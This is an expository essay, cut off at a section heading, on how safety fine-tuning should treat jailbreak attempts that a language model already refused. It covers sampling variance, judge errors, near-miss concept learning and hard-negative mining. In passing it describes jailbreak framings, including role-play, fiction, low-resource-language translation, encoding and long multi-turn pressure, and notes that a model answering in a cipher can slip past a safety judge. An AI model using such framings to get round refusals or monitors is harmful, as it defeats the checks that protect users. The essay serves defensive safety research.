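# How safety fine-tuning should use attacks the model already resisted

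## What counts as an attack the model resisted?

Safety fine-tuning trains a large language model to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon or breaking into someone's bank account. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text from a vast body of writing, and developers usually mix it with the training that teaches the model to follow instructions. A model refuses when it declines a request, with or without giving a reason, and withholds what the user asked for.

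A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusal of a harmful request, often by presenting the request as fiction, role-play or code. Jailbreaks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of attacks in a test set that obtain a harmful response. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight models with downloadable weights 264 harmful requests, first in plain words and then reworked with eleven known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the jailbreaks, so more than four in five jailbreak attempts failed. Developers accumulate failed attacks like these when they attack their own models to find weak points before outsiders do.

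A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero and would be useless. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. It is most likely for benign look-alikes, which are harmless requests worded or framed like an attack, such as a shopkeeper's question about how shoplifters work. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety score and over-refusal rate across 32 systems. Any method of training refusals therefore needs to be scored on both attacks and harmless requests.

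Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a prompt with a target response and raises the probability of that response. Preference training gives it two responses to the same prompt and shifts probability towards the one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each is scored with a reward, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward can discourage refusal as well as encourage it. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), half of the reward on harmless prompts came from a second language model that checked whether the response was a refusal.

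### What to do with a failed attack

A resisted attack is an adversarial prompt with a harmful aim, together with a response from the model that did not give the harmful help. An invented record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harmful aim | Get into a neighbour's email account |
| Framing | A scene for a crime novel in which the heroine explains every step |
| Response | The model declines to give the steps and offers to write the scene without them |
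| Test | 8 responses sampled, none harmful |
| Model | Version and date of the test |

A developer can keep the record as a positive example. They add the prompt and the refusal to the training data so that the model learns to imitate the refusal, hoping that later training won't weaken this behaviour.

The record can also serve as a contrasting example, in which case its value depends on what it is paired with. One natural partner is a similar but benign request, with the same novel and heroine, who this time finds out that someone has been reading her own email. The model should write that scene and decline the other, so the pair isolates the difference that matters.

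Or the developer can leave the record out, reasoning that the model already does the right thing and has nothing to learn from it.

Published training pipelines already make this choice, often by filtering examples. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered its jailbroken version. This excluded resisted attacks and left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) dropped every prompt on which the model never failed. For prompts on which it sometimes failed, they used one of the model's own safe responses as the training target. By the definition above, that response and its prompt are a resisted attack, so their pipeline excludes some resisted attacks and trains on others as positive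 examples.

The rule "leave out what the model resisted" could apply to prompts or to individual responses. For example, if a model receives the same attack prompt 64 times and complies once, it has resisted 63 attacks and one has succeeded.

### One refusal is one draw

A language model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. A rollout is one response sampled this way, and a prompt's harmful rate is the share of its rollouts that judges label harmful.

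Let *p* be the true harmful rate, the share that an endless run of rollouts would approach. If rollouts are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *K* of them is

(1 − *p*)^*K*.

If an attack's harmful rate *p* is 1%, a single rollout has a 99% chance of being clean, so a one-shot test will almost always classify the attack as resisted. After *K* clean rollouts, the highest harmful rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*K* = 0.05.

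| Rollouts (*K*) | Chance of no failure if the true rate is 1% | Highest rate still compatible with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 8 | 92% | 31% |
| 64 | 53% | 4.6% |
| 299 | 5% | 1.0% |

Eight clean answers, as in the record about the neighbour's email, are consistent with an attack that works nearly one time in three. Even 64 are consistent with one that works about one time in 22. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a roughly 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, without any improvement in the attack.

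Nguyen and colleagues showed the effect in Llama 2-7B, a real model, though an old and small one. In the baseline test, the model gave no successful answer to any of 50 harmful requests, which were sent without a jailbreak. When they sampled 100 answers to each request, an automated evaluator that scored how specific and convincing the answers were found at least one success for half of the requests. The model could therefore fail on requests it had seemed to resist, though half is probably somewhat too high an estimate. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and picking one answer out of 100 also picks out the evaluator's mistakes.

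Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found similar instability in four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 plain harmful requests under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests changed label among "refuse", "partial" and "comply". For Llama 3.1 8B, a single sampled answer matched the verdict from all 20 in 92.5% of cases. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next word, and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. A prompt's harmful rate therefore depends on the model and the sampling settings, and a refusal logged at temperature zero is weak evidence of how a product will behave at a higher temperature.

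Gupta and colleagues provide the most useful counts of resisted attacks because they sampled each jailbreak prompt many times. They took 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of adversarial prompts, and drew 64 rollouts for each at temperature 1. They counted a rollout as harmful when at least two of three safety classifiers labeled it harmful. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, produced no harmful rollouts for 2,607 prompts, only harmful rollouts for 5, and a mix for 2,388. The counts for the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 were similar, at 2,504, 8 and 2,488 respectively.

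Almost no attack succeeded against the 8B model every time, but nearly half succeeded some of the time. Gupta and colleagues' distribution of harmful rates implies that, with only one rollout per prompt, about 4,500 of the 5,000 attacks would have looked resisted, including around 1,900 that sometimes succeed. A filter that checks a single answer sorts prompts partly by luck, since an attack with a harmful rate of 20% is counted as resisted four times in five.

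Even 64 rollouts don't clearly separate prompts that never fail from those that sometimes do. In the easier half of the prompts that sometimes failed, 39% (about 470 prompts) failed exactly once. If such a prompt's true failure rate is one in 64, a new batch of 64 rollouts would show no failures more than a third of the time, and the prompt would move to the "never" group. Some prompts in the "never" group would also fail in a new batch and move to the "sometimes" group.

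These 470 single failures also allow a rough estimate of how often the 2,607 never-failed prompts would still produce harmful answers. The Good–Turing rule, which estimates the frequency of unseen events from the number of events seen exactly once, divides 470 by 64. It predicts that one more rollout on each never-failed prompt would produce about seven harmful answers in all, an average harmful rate near 0.3%. The evidence about any one prompt is weak, because 64 rollouts without a failure cannot rule out a harmful rate of 4.6% for that prompt. The set is therefore good enough for a developer who wants a large batch of mostly reliable refusals, but not for one who wants to certify that the model will refuse a particular dangerous request.

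Gupta and colleagues left out the prompts the model never failed on because they give no sign of how hard they are for the model. That reason concerns whether the prompts are useful for training, and it applies even if the model isn't immune to them.

### Errors by the judge

The estimate above assumes that the single failures were real. Automated judges label the rollouts, because 320,000 are too many for people to read, and these judges make mistakes. They can label a successful attack as resisted by missing a harmful answer, or a resisted attack as successful by flagging a harmless one.

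Sampling more rollouts per prompt makes a false alarm more likely. If the judges wrongly flag one harmless answer in 100, a prompt that the model always resists has a 47% chance of showing at least one "failure" in 64 rollouts. Some of the 470 prompts that failed once may well be prompts the model always resists.

Real judges can be much worse than that. Maple and colleagues checked their panel of judges against human labels on responses to jailbreaks. The panel passed 16.4% of the violating answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. They had tuned it to miss little harm, which tends to raise false alarms. If errors occurred independently at these rates, an attack the model always resisted would go unflagged across eight rollouts only 2% of the time. Missed harm would matter far less under the same assumption. For a prompt that truly elicits a violating answer 1% of the time, it would raise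 the chance of a clean record over 64 rollouts from 53% to about 58%.

The weak point of that comparison is its assumption that the judge's errors are independent across rollouts. If a model answers a prompt in a cipher that the judge cannot read, the judge will miss every harmful answer, and the recorded harmful rate will be zero regardless of the true rate or the number of rollouts.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers to attacks, all of which one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and found 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges performed on average only slightly better than chance. Because the annotators saw only flagged answers, the audit mainly measures false alarms and gives little information about how many harmful answers judges miss. Gupta and colleagues used a majority vote to reduce judge errors, which can correct mistakes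 that judges make separately but not those they share. In the audit, the judges were almost unanimously wrong on some kinds of request, and one of them, Llama-Guard-3, was also one of the three voters in the Gupta study.

### Harmless answers that are not refusals

Responses correctly labelled "not harmful" can still differ in how the model behaves. Irpan and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Flash resisting jailbreaks either by refusing directly or by playing the requested role without answering the question. *A Coin Flip for Safety* puts this kind of evasion at the second of five levels, between explicit refusal and partial compliance.

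Maple and colleagues separately score whether a response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives usable help. In most categories, a response violates their standard only if it gets the top score on either measure. A response that condemns the act and then explains how to do it is therefore a violation. If a response describes the act neutrally and offers some common knowledge, the attack counts as resisted, even though the model didn't refuse anything.

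Other answers are harmless because the model was confused. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates the request into a language with little training data. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% under their stricter evaluator. When they read the final answers of one model, Vicuna, 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English. Maple and colleagues raise the same possibility for encoded prompts, where a weak model may respond harmlessly because it failed to decode the request. A more capable successor could decode it and comply.

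This matters more for training than for measurement, because supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to give whatever response is recorded. Gupta and colleagues chose each target response at random from the answers their judges had not labeled harmful, so the model could be trained to imitate an evasive or confused answer. A developer who wants to preserve refusals has to check that the recorded responses are refusals.

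A model may also give a real refusal in response to the wrong feature of the prompt. Three of the eight systems that Maple and colleagues tested, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to the same requests in plain words. These systems may recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse it regardless of content, they may misread the prompts, or the judges may misread their answers. The results don't show which explanation is right. Each case gets the label "resisted", but a system that refuses based on style would also refuse harmless prompts written in that style.

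A refusal may also come from a filter rather than the model. Commercial systems often filter both the model's inputs and its outputs. On a set of difficult harmless prompts, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Anthropic's Opus 5, while the model itself refused a further 6.2%. The filter therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal. Logs of blocked attacks may likewise contain no response from the model, and then there is no way to tell from them what it would have done.

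### Weak attackers and changed models

An attack can fail because the attacker was weak. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), a study of language models that write jailbreaks for other language models, found that success depends on the gap in general ability between the two, and that an attacker works well only when it is at least as capable as its target. Many failed attacks by a weak model may therefore be better evidence of its weakness than of the target's resistance.

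Whether a model resists also depends on the attacker's skill. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques with 500 combinations that experts had put together. For the two weaker of the four models, the experts found more combinations that worked on most requests in a field, about six times as many against one model and thirteen times as many against the other, with half as many tries. Neither approach found any against the other two models, so finding none doesn't always mean the test was weak. But those attacks were fixed in advance. Adaptive attackers, who revise a prompt after seeing how the model responds, are stronger still, and resisting a fixed list is little evidence that a model would resist them.

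Milder changes to an attack can be enough to make it succeed. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the best single version of an attack fails on some requests where other versions of the same attack succeed. Attacks can also succeed through persistence. In one setting of *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all responses were safe at the opening, but only roughly 45% were by the eleventh turn. Resisting an attack in the first reply shows only that the model resisted the opening, so the label should include the length of the conversation.

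The model changes too, and newer versions are not reliably safer. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) measured attack success rates of 19.0% for Google's Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. With three runs per model, these results indicate only the direction of change. However, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers eight releases, also found that attacks succeeded more often after updates in the GPT and Claude families and less often in the Pixtral and Qwen families. A refusal by last year's model is therefore weak evidence that this year's model will refuse. Each round of fine-tuning also shifts the rates of harmful responses that the developer measured beforehand, though on a smaller scale.

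Irpan and colleagues describe another way a record can become outdated, which retesting the attack would not detect. Developers revise their rules about what a model should answer, but training on a stored refusal still teaches the old rule. If the new rules allow the request, the same prompt and response no longer count as a resisted attack and become an example of over-refusal.

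## Is a refusal under attack a positive or a negative example?

Whether a refusal under attack is a positive or a negative example depends on the concept the learner is learning. In machine learning, a concept is a category with a rule for membership. A positive example belongs to the category and a negative example doesn't. A resisted attack consists of a prompt and a response, so it can be an example of several concepts at once.

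If the concept is "requests to refuse", an attack prompt is a positive example because its aim is harmful, whether or not the model refused it. A benign look-alike is a negative example. It is a near miss if it differs from the attack only in the decisive respect, the lack of a harmful aim.

Developers train an attacking model to write jailbreaks. The model has to learn which attacks work, so successful attacks are its positive examples and resisted attacks are its negative ones. MART, for example, alternates between training an attacking model and training its target.

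In preference training, the refusal is the better response to an attack and a harmful rollout is the worse one. Some resisted attacks can't supply this pair because they never produce a harmful rollout. More than half of the jailbreak prompts that Gupta and colleagues tried on Llama-3-8B never succeeded. When a harmless prompt only resembles an attack, the refusal is the worse response.

Safety fine-tuning mainly has to teach the concept "requests to refuse". Near-miss learning, one of the oldest ideas in machine learning, describes precisely which examples help teach such a concept.

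### Winston's arch

The idea comes from Winston's *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), a doctoral thesis at MIT that also appeared as a book chapter in 1975. The program in the thesis learned what an arch is from arrangements of toy blocks. It worked on descriptions of the blocks, which listed the parts and the relations between them, such as "the left block supports the top block". Winston, in *Lecture 15*, of an MIT course, goes through the steps:

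1. The teacher shows an arch, two upright blocks that support a white brick. The program stores the description as its first model, with no indication of which parts matter.
2. The teacher takes the top off the uprights and says that the result is not an arch. Only the support relations have gone, so the program marks them as required.
3. The teacher puts the top back, pushes the uprights together and says that this is not an arch either. The only change is that the uprights touch, so the program marks touching as forbidden.
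4. The teacher shows an arch with a red top. The program widens the permitted colour from white to "white or red". If blue is the only other colour in this world, an arch with a blue top leads the program to permit any colour.
5. The teacher shows an arch with a wedge on top. The program replaces "brick" with a broader category that covers bricks and wedges.

Positive examples always make the model more general, and near misses always make it more specific.

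The program learns from a negative example only if the example has exactly one kind of difference from the model. *Mega-R7. Near Misses, Arch Learning*, an MIT OpenCourseWare recitation for the same course, explains why. If a non-arch differs from the model in two respects, either could be the reason it isn't an arch, so the program changes nothing. A positive example can differ in any number of respects, because none of those differences stopped it from being an arch.

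The recitation also has a case that resembles a resisted attack. A program is learning about lamps, and its model allows heights from 11 to 24 inches. The teacher presents a 60-inch object as a negative example. The model already excludes it, so normally nothing changes.

Learning without the one-difference restriction is possible but can be slow. *Efficient Specialization of Relational Concepts* (VanLehn, 1989) describes Sierra, a program that searched for every way of narrowing a rule to exclude a negative example. Sierra often needed 30 hours or more to process a few negative examples when it had 30 to 150 candidate conditions to choose from. A faster algorithm cut this to a minute or two.

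Winston's method relies heavily on the teacher. Whether two block structures differ in only one respect depends on how the program describes them, so a teacher who doesn't know the description can't be sure of producing a near miss. The program also keeps no record of past examples, so its result depends on their order and it can't handle examples that contradict each other. Not knowing the description is the serious problem for safety fine-tuning, because nobody has a complete list of the features a language model uses to tell one request from another.

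### Near misses without a teacher

Later systems found near misses on their own. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2015) describes the most relevant one, ALIGN. When ALIGN receives a labelled example, it searches its memory for similar examples with a different label. A pair that passes a similarity threshold counts as a near miss. Anything that only the positive example has becomes a possible requirement, and anything that only the negative example has becomes a possible prohibition. ALIGN then discards any that further positive examples contradict. It can also keep several descriptions of one concept, which Winston's program could not.

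McLure and colleagues compared ALIGN with two simpler methods. One classified a new case by the most similar stored example. The other merged similar examples into prototypes but did not use near misses. On 44 sketches of objects such as arches, bridges and triangles, both simpler methods reached 55% accuracy, where chance was 21%, and ALIGN improved on them by 7%. On 60 regions of a strategy-game map, to be labeled as straits, bays, islands and so on, ALIGN reached 77%, against 62% for prototypes and 53% for stored examples. ALIGN's lead over prototypes on the map amounts to only nine regions, and both figures are peaks over a range of similarity thresholds.

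When the threshold was too low, ALIGN compared examples that were not very alike and produced many requirements based on incidental differences. When it was too high, ALIGN formed small clusters of positive examples, so it had less basis for discarding bad requirements.

McLure, Friedman and Forbus tested an earlier version of the system, also on 44 sketches. They reported in 2010, in *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses*, that near-miss analysis raised accuracy from 79% to 86%. False positives, such as non-arches accepted as arches, fell from eight to two, but false negatives rose from one to four because some of the new requirements were too strict. If the concept is "requests to refuse", a false positive is an over-refusal and a false negative is an attack that gets through. The counts are tiny, but they suggest that benign look-alikes could reduce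 over-refusal while letting more attacks succeed, a risk developers should check for.

Automated methods still need someone who knows the terms used in the description. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) uses near misses to explain rules that a program has already learned. To explain "grandfather", the algorithm changes "male" to "female" and finds a grandmother, or changes "parent" to "child" and finds a grandson. Which changes count as minimal depends on the subject, and a person has to tell the algorithm which terms are opposites.

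### Eight rules for one refusal

An invented case shows what each kind of example contributes. A learner describes every request by three yes/no features: a role-play frame, a mention of locks and an intent to steal. Its candidate rules are conjunctive, meaning each rule lists features and requires refusal when all of them are present.

The first example is a refused attack with all three features. The user asks the model to play a master burglar and explain how to open the lock on a neighbour's shed, because the user wants the bicycle inside. A rule that fits this refusal can require any subset of the three features, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such rules, including "refuse everything", which requires none of them. VanLehn shows that the same count holds for relational descriptions like Winston's if different variables stand for different objects, because the generalisations of a conjunction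 then correspond to the subsets of its conditions.

| Next example | Right response | Features in the surviving rules | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with role-play, locks and intent | Refuse | Any selection of the three | 8 |
| Same role-play, but the shed is the user's own | Answer | Intent; intent and role-play; intent and locks; all three | 4 |
| Plain request for help with the neighbour's lock, to steal the bicycle | Refuse | Intent; intent and locks | 2 |
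| Burglar role-play about how to steal a wallet | Refuse | Intent | 1 |
| The first attack again | Refuse | Intent | 1 |

The repeat would have removed nothing at any point in the sequence, since a rule that fitted the attack once fits it again.

The harmless twin (the request about the user's own shed) and the varied attacks remove different errors. Without the twin, the three distinct attacks leave two possible rules, "refuse if there is intent to steal" and "refuse everything". No further attack can separate them, because refusing everything is the right response to every attack. With the twin but no varied attacks, four rules remain, and three of them would allow some harmful requests. For example, a learner that refuses only when it sees both role-play and intent to steal would help anyone who asked for the theft in plain words.

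Harmless examples are most useful when they are close to the attacks. The twin removes four rules, whereas a harmless request with none of the three features, such as one for a pancake recipe, removes only "refuse everything". New attacks are most useful when they are far from the old ones. A plain request for help with a theft that involved no locks would have cut the remaining four rules to one in a single step. Even with twenty features, which would give more than a million rules, one twin and one attack with intent and none of the other nineteen features would still leave only one rule after the first attack.

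A single wrong label can leave the learner with no rule. Suppose the model refuses a harmless role-play about locks and the developer labels the record a resisted attack. All four rules that survived the twin require intent, so the mislabelled record eliminates them all.

By this logic, a resisted attack is informative when its surface differs from earlier attacks but its harmful aim is the same. But the count assumes a learner with no rule yet, and a developer's model already has one. If the model refused an attack, its current behaviour already fits that attack, much as the lamp model already excluded the 60-inch object, so the attack can't reveal a fault. If the model refuses requests for help with theft only when they include role-play, a plain request will succeed and expose the gap.

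A varied set of attacks that the model resisted can still help train a new model that has not yet learned to refuse. It can also help an existing model keep refusing such attacks while other training changes it. If the existing model wrongly refuses a harmless prompt that resembles one of these attacks, training it to answer that prompt can correct the mistake directly.

### Learning by degrees

A neural network doesn't keep a list of rules and cross them off. It adjusts numerical weights a little after each example. The smallest version of this that fits the burglary case gives each of the three features a weight. The probability of refusal is

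*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)),

where *s* is the sum of the weights of the features present in the request. A training step on a refused attack raises the weight of every feature present by an amount proportional to 1 − *q*. A step on a harmless request that the model should answer lowers the weights of its features by an amount proportional to *q*.

Suppose all three weights start at zero and training repeats the first attack. The weights rise equally, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. When the model refuses the attack 99% of the time, it also refuses the harmless twin 96% of the time and a harmless request whose only feature is role-play 82% of the time. In the logical version, a repeat removed no rules and did no harm, but here each repeat increases over-refusal, though by less each time, since 1 − *q* shrinks as the model becomes more certain.

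Varied attacks help less than the table suggests. If training rotates evenly through the three different attacks in small steps until the model refuses the first one 99% of the time, it still refuses the twin about 93% of the time. Intent gains weight fastest because it appears in every attack. But refused attacks never lower the weight of role-play or locks; only harmless requests with those features do.

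The two learners differ because the conjunctive learner cannot express "refuse if there is role-play or intent". Every refused attack in the example fits that rule, and a network can roughly follow it because any large enough weight produces a refusal on its own. Much over-refusal looks like this kind of error, in which a surface cue alone triggers a refusal, so the case for harmless twins is stronger for a network than for the rule learner.

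Researchers describe the same problem in language models, which have far more than three features and form those features themselves. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to training that ties refusal to both the harmful and the harmless cues in harmful queries. To reason about influence, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) treats a prompt as the sum of two signals, its intent and its surface wording, without claiming that these are separate parts inside the network. Its hypothesis is that boilerplate refusals make the problem worse, because training repeatedly pairs the same stock phrase with the surface cues of harmful prompts. If that is right, a batch of resisted attacks with near-identical refusals is a poor set of positive examples even when the prompts vary.

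*Safety for Whom?* (2026) comes closest to testing near misses on a language model. Each of its boundary pairs consists of two prompts about the same named event or institution. The harmless prompt asks for a factual explanation, and the harmful one asks the model to advocate or persuade. Adding these pairs to the training data sharply reduced over-refusal on harmless prompts near the boundary, while refusal of harmful prompts stayed high. The reduction appeared with and without another component of the training recipe, and adding a verification step brought no significant further improvement. Training on the pairs did not obviously let more attacks through, as McLure's false negatives might have suggested it would.

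This is good evidence that pairs of this kind help, but weaker evidence that they help because they differ in only one respect, since adding the pairs also changes how many boundary examples the model sees. It is also unclear whether the network learns to separate requests for explanation from requests for persuasion, as intended, or learns to react to words like "persuade". Sanitised twins, which developers make by removing the harm from a harmful request, carry the same risk of teaching the network to react to particular words if the rewriting always removes the same ones.

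Gupta and colleagues used a looser contrast. They trained the model to answer harmless prompts from WildJailbreak that look like jailbreaks, with role-play preambles or hypothetical framings. These prompts share the style of the attacks but aren't matched to particular ones, so most are not near misses in Winston's sense. In the weighted example, training on them would still lower the weight of role-play, which is necessary.

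Gupta and colleagues drew four rollouts per harmless prompt, kept the prompt if at least one was not a refusal, and used a non-refusing rollout as the training target. Llama-3-8B refused 17.5% of the time, and 91% of the prompts were kept. If every prompt had the same 17.5% chance of being refused, nearly all of them would have been kept, so the refusals must have been concentrated on particular prompts. The selection discarded the 9% of prompts that the model refused all four times, which account for about half of all its refusals on this set.

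The filter therefore removed the harmless prompts that the model got wrong most consistently, which are the most useful for training by the near-miss argument. It had to remove them because the model had produced no helpful answer to imitate. A developer who wanted to train on those prompts would need to get answers from another model or from people, or draw many more rollouts in the hope that one is not a refusal.

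## How much can a learner gain from examples it already gets right?

Training a neural network means reducing a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the right ones. The gradient of the loss sets the direction and size of each change to the network's weights. Some losses have zero gradient on any example the network gets right by a wide enough margin, while others have a gradient that shrinks but never reaches zero. How much the network can learn from an example it already gets right therefore depends partly on the loss.

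### Triplets with nothing left to teach

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, in *FaceNet* (2015), described a face-recognition system that turns each photograph into a point, so that the distance between two points measures how alike the faces are. It trains on three photographs at a time. The anchor and the positive show the same person, and the negative shows someone else. The triplet loss is

max(0, *d*(anchor, positive) − *d*(anchor, negative) + margin),

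where *d* is distance. The loss is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least the margin. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the positive lies at a distance of 0.5.

| Distance to the negative | Loss | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | Easy |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | Semi-hard |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | Hard |

An easy triplet produces no gradient, so training on it changes nothing. Such triplets soon make up most of those available. One standard set of bird photographs has 5,864 training images of 100 species, which allow about two billion triplets. *Fine-grained Categorization and Dataset Bootstrapping using Deep Metric Learning* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) found that many randomly drawn triplets had almost no loss. Only a few examples in each batch affected the network, which made training slow and unstable. Hard-negative mining avoids this by searching for negatives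 that still produce a loss.

This is a good argument for excluding easy examples, but it is mainly about computing time. An easy triplet does no damage, but it takes a place in the batch that a more useful triplet could have had.

### When the hardest negatives backfire

Training only on the hardest negatives, which are the network's worst mistakes, can make the network collapse, meaning that it maps every photograph to the same point. The triplets in the table show how this can happen. If all the photographs land on one point, every distance is zero and every triplet's loss equals the margin, 0.2. This would lower the hard triplet's loss from 0.3 to 0.2 but raise the semi-hard triplet's loss from 0.1 to 0.2.

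Schroff and colleagues therefore chose semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive but still within the margin. Collapse would raise the loss on every such triplet.

The hardest negatives don't always cause collapse. Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem*, point out that the FaceNet team saw collapse with batches of thousands of images. Hermans and colleagues used batches of 72, saw no collapse, and got their best results from the hardest negatives. A plausible reason is that the hardest of several thousand negatives is much more extreme than the hardest of about seventy.

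Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for hard negatives, proving that minimising the triplet loss on the hardest negatives is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to bringing the network as close as possible to one that separates the classes perfectly. But they assume that the network's outputs keep some minimum spread in every direction. A collapsed network has no spread, so the result doesn't show that training will avoid collapse.

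Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, traced the failure to two causes. The first is that image networks often rescale each output to length one. A training step separates the negative from the anchor by subtracting a small multiple of the anchor from it. If the two nearly coincide, the subtraction only shortens the negative, and the rescaling undoes it. The second is that all images share the same weights. A change that moves the anchor towards the positive also moves a nearby negative in the same direction, so the anchor and negative can end up closer together instead of separating.

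The repair changes the loss only when the negative is more similar to the anchor than the positive is. Training then stops pulling the anchor and the positive together and only pushes the negative away. The paper compares the repaired loss with semi-hard selection on five image collections, measuring how often the closest match to a test image belonged to the right class. On Hotels-50K, a collection of hotel-room photographs, the score rose from 18.8% to 29.2%. On the other four, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 5.5 percentage points. Hard triplets stayed common during training on the hotel photographs and became much rarer on the others, which suggests that hard examples help most when the model still makes many mistakes.

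Labelling errors are a separate problem that a better loss doesn't remove. A photograph filed under the wrong name still looks like the other photographs of the same person, so training treats it as an extremely hard negative. Cui and colleagues avoided the hardest triplets because trying to satisfy mislabelled data ruined overall performance. Instead, they had people check some of their hard negatives. Their classifier proposed photographs for each species of flower, and human labellers marked the wrong ones, which then served as negatives. In safety data, a judge's false alarm can similarly make a resisted attack look like an especially informative failure.

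### A gradient that shrinks but never reaches zero

Language models usually train with a logistic type of loss. For a single decision between refusing and complying, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model makes the right choice. As in the burglary example, each training step raises *s*, the model's score for the right choice, in proportion to 1 − *p*. This factor is 0.02 at *p* = 0.98 and 0.70 at *p* = 0.30. It would therefore take 35 attacks that the model refuses 98% of the time to match the effect of one that it refuses 30% of the time. That holds only if the gradients align, meaning that all 35 examples change the weights in the same direction. If the examples rely on different features of the prompt, their effects partly cancel or fall on different weights.

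The same formula shows how slowly an easy example improves. If training repeats one example in small steps, the time needed to raise the score from *s*₁ to *s*₂ is proportional to

(*s*₂ − *s*₁) + (e^(*s*₂) − e^(*s*₁)).

Raising the refusal rate from 30% to 50% takes 1.4 units of training, while raising it from 98% to 99% takes 50.7, about 36 times as much. The second gain is still useful because it cuts the attack's chance of success from 2% to 1%, so an attacker who can try many times should expect to need roughly twice as many attempts.

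Gupta and colleagues' counts for Llama-3-8B allow a rough estimate for a whole set of attacks. If each prompt shifts the model's decision in proportion to the prompt's harmful rate, then by the earlier estimate, the 2,607 prompts that never produced a failure would contribute about 7 units in total, and the other 2,393 would contribute about 490. More than half of the prompts would then supply less than 2% of the total shift. By this estimate, a developer who drops the resisted attacks from a mixed set loses almost nothing that could correct the model's decisions.

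When a training set contains only easy examples, Adam, a widely used optimiser, can still move the weights nearly as far as it would on hard ones. Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so if all the gradients are small, it scales them up. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that training will leave the model almost unchanged.

### What happened when researchers removed the easy examples

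These calculations treat examples one at a time, but examples can also affect what a network learns from the others. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) tested this by training the model RoBERTa-large on language classification and recording the probability it gave each example's correct label after every pass through the data. They called an example easy to learn if this probability stayed high, hard to learn if it stayed low, and ambiguous if it varied widely.

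They then trained new copies of the model on different thirds of the data. The results below are for WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions that test common sense. The last column gives accuracy on a similar test that other researchers built independently.

| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on the separate test |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
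| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hardest third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the easiest third of the examples gave worse results than training on a random third on both tests, and training on the most ambiguous third beat training on the full dataset on the separate test. Taken alone, these results would be a strong argument for dropping easy examples.

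But when Swayamdipta and colleagues cut the ambiguous set to 17% of the data or less, the model failed to learn, scoring no better than chance even after several restarts. With random sets, the model still learned until the set shrank to 1% of the data. Replacing a tenth of the 17% ambiguous set with easy examples let the model learn again. This mixed set beat a random set of the same size on WinoGrande, but not on the separate test. Adding too many easy examples lowered accuracy again.

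The hard examples also included many labelling errors. Swayamdipta and colleagues built a simple detector that flagged low-confidence examples, and relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples by hand. On WinoGrande, the people checking the examples found 67% of the flagged ones mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others.

This evidence is limited for refusals mainly because RoBERTa had to learn its task from scratch, and the easy examples helped it start learning. Those "easy" examples were ones the model learned to answer during training, whereas a resisted attack is one the model already handled correctly before training. The experiment therefore supports including easy refusals when teaching a new model to refuse, but it is weaker evidence that a model which already refuses needs them.

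### Questions that failed to fool the model

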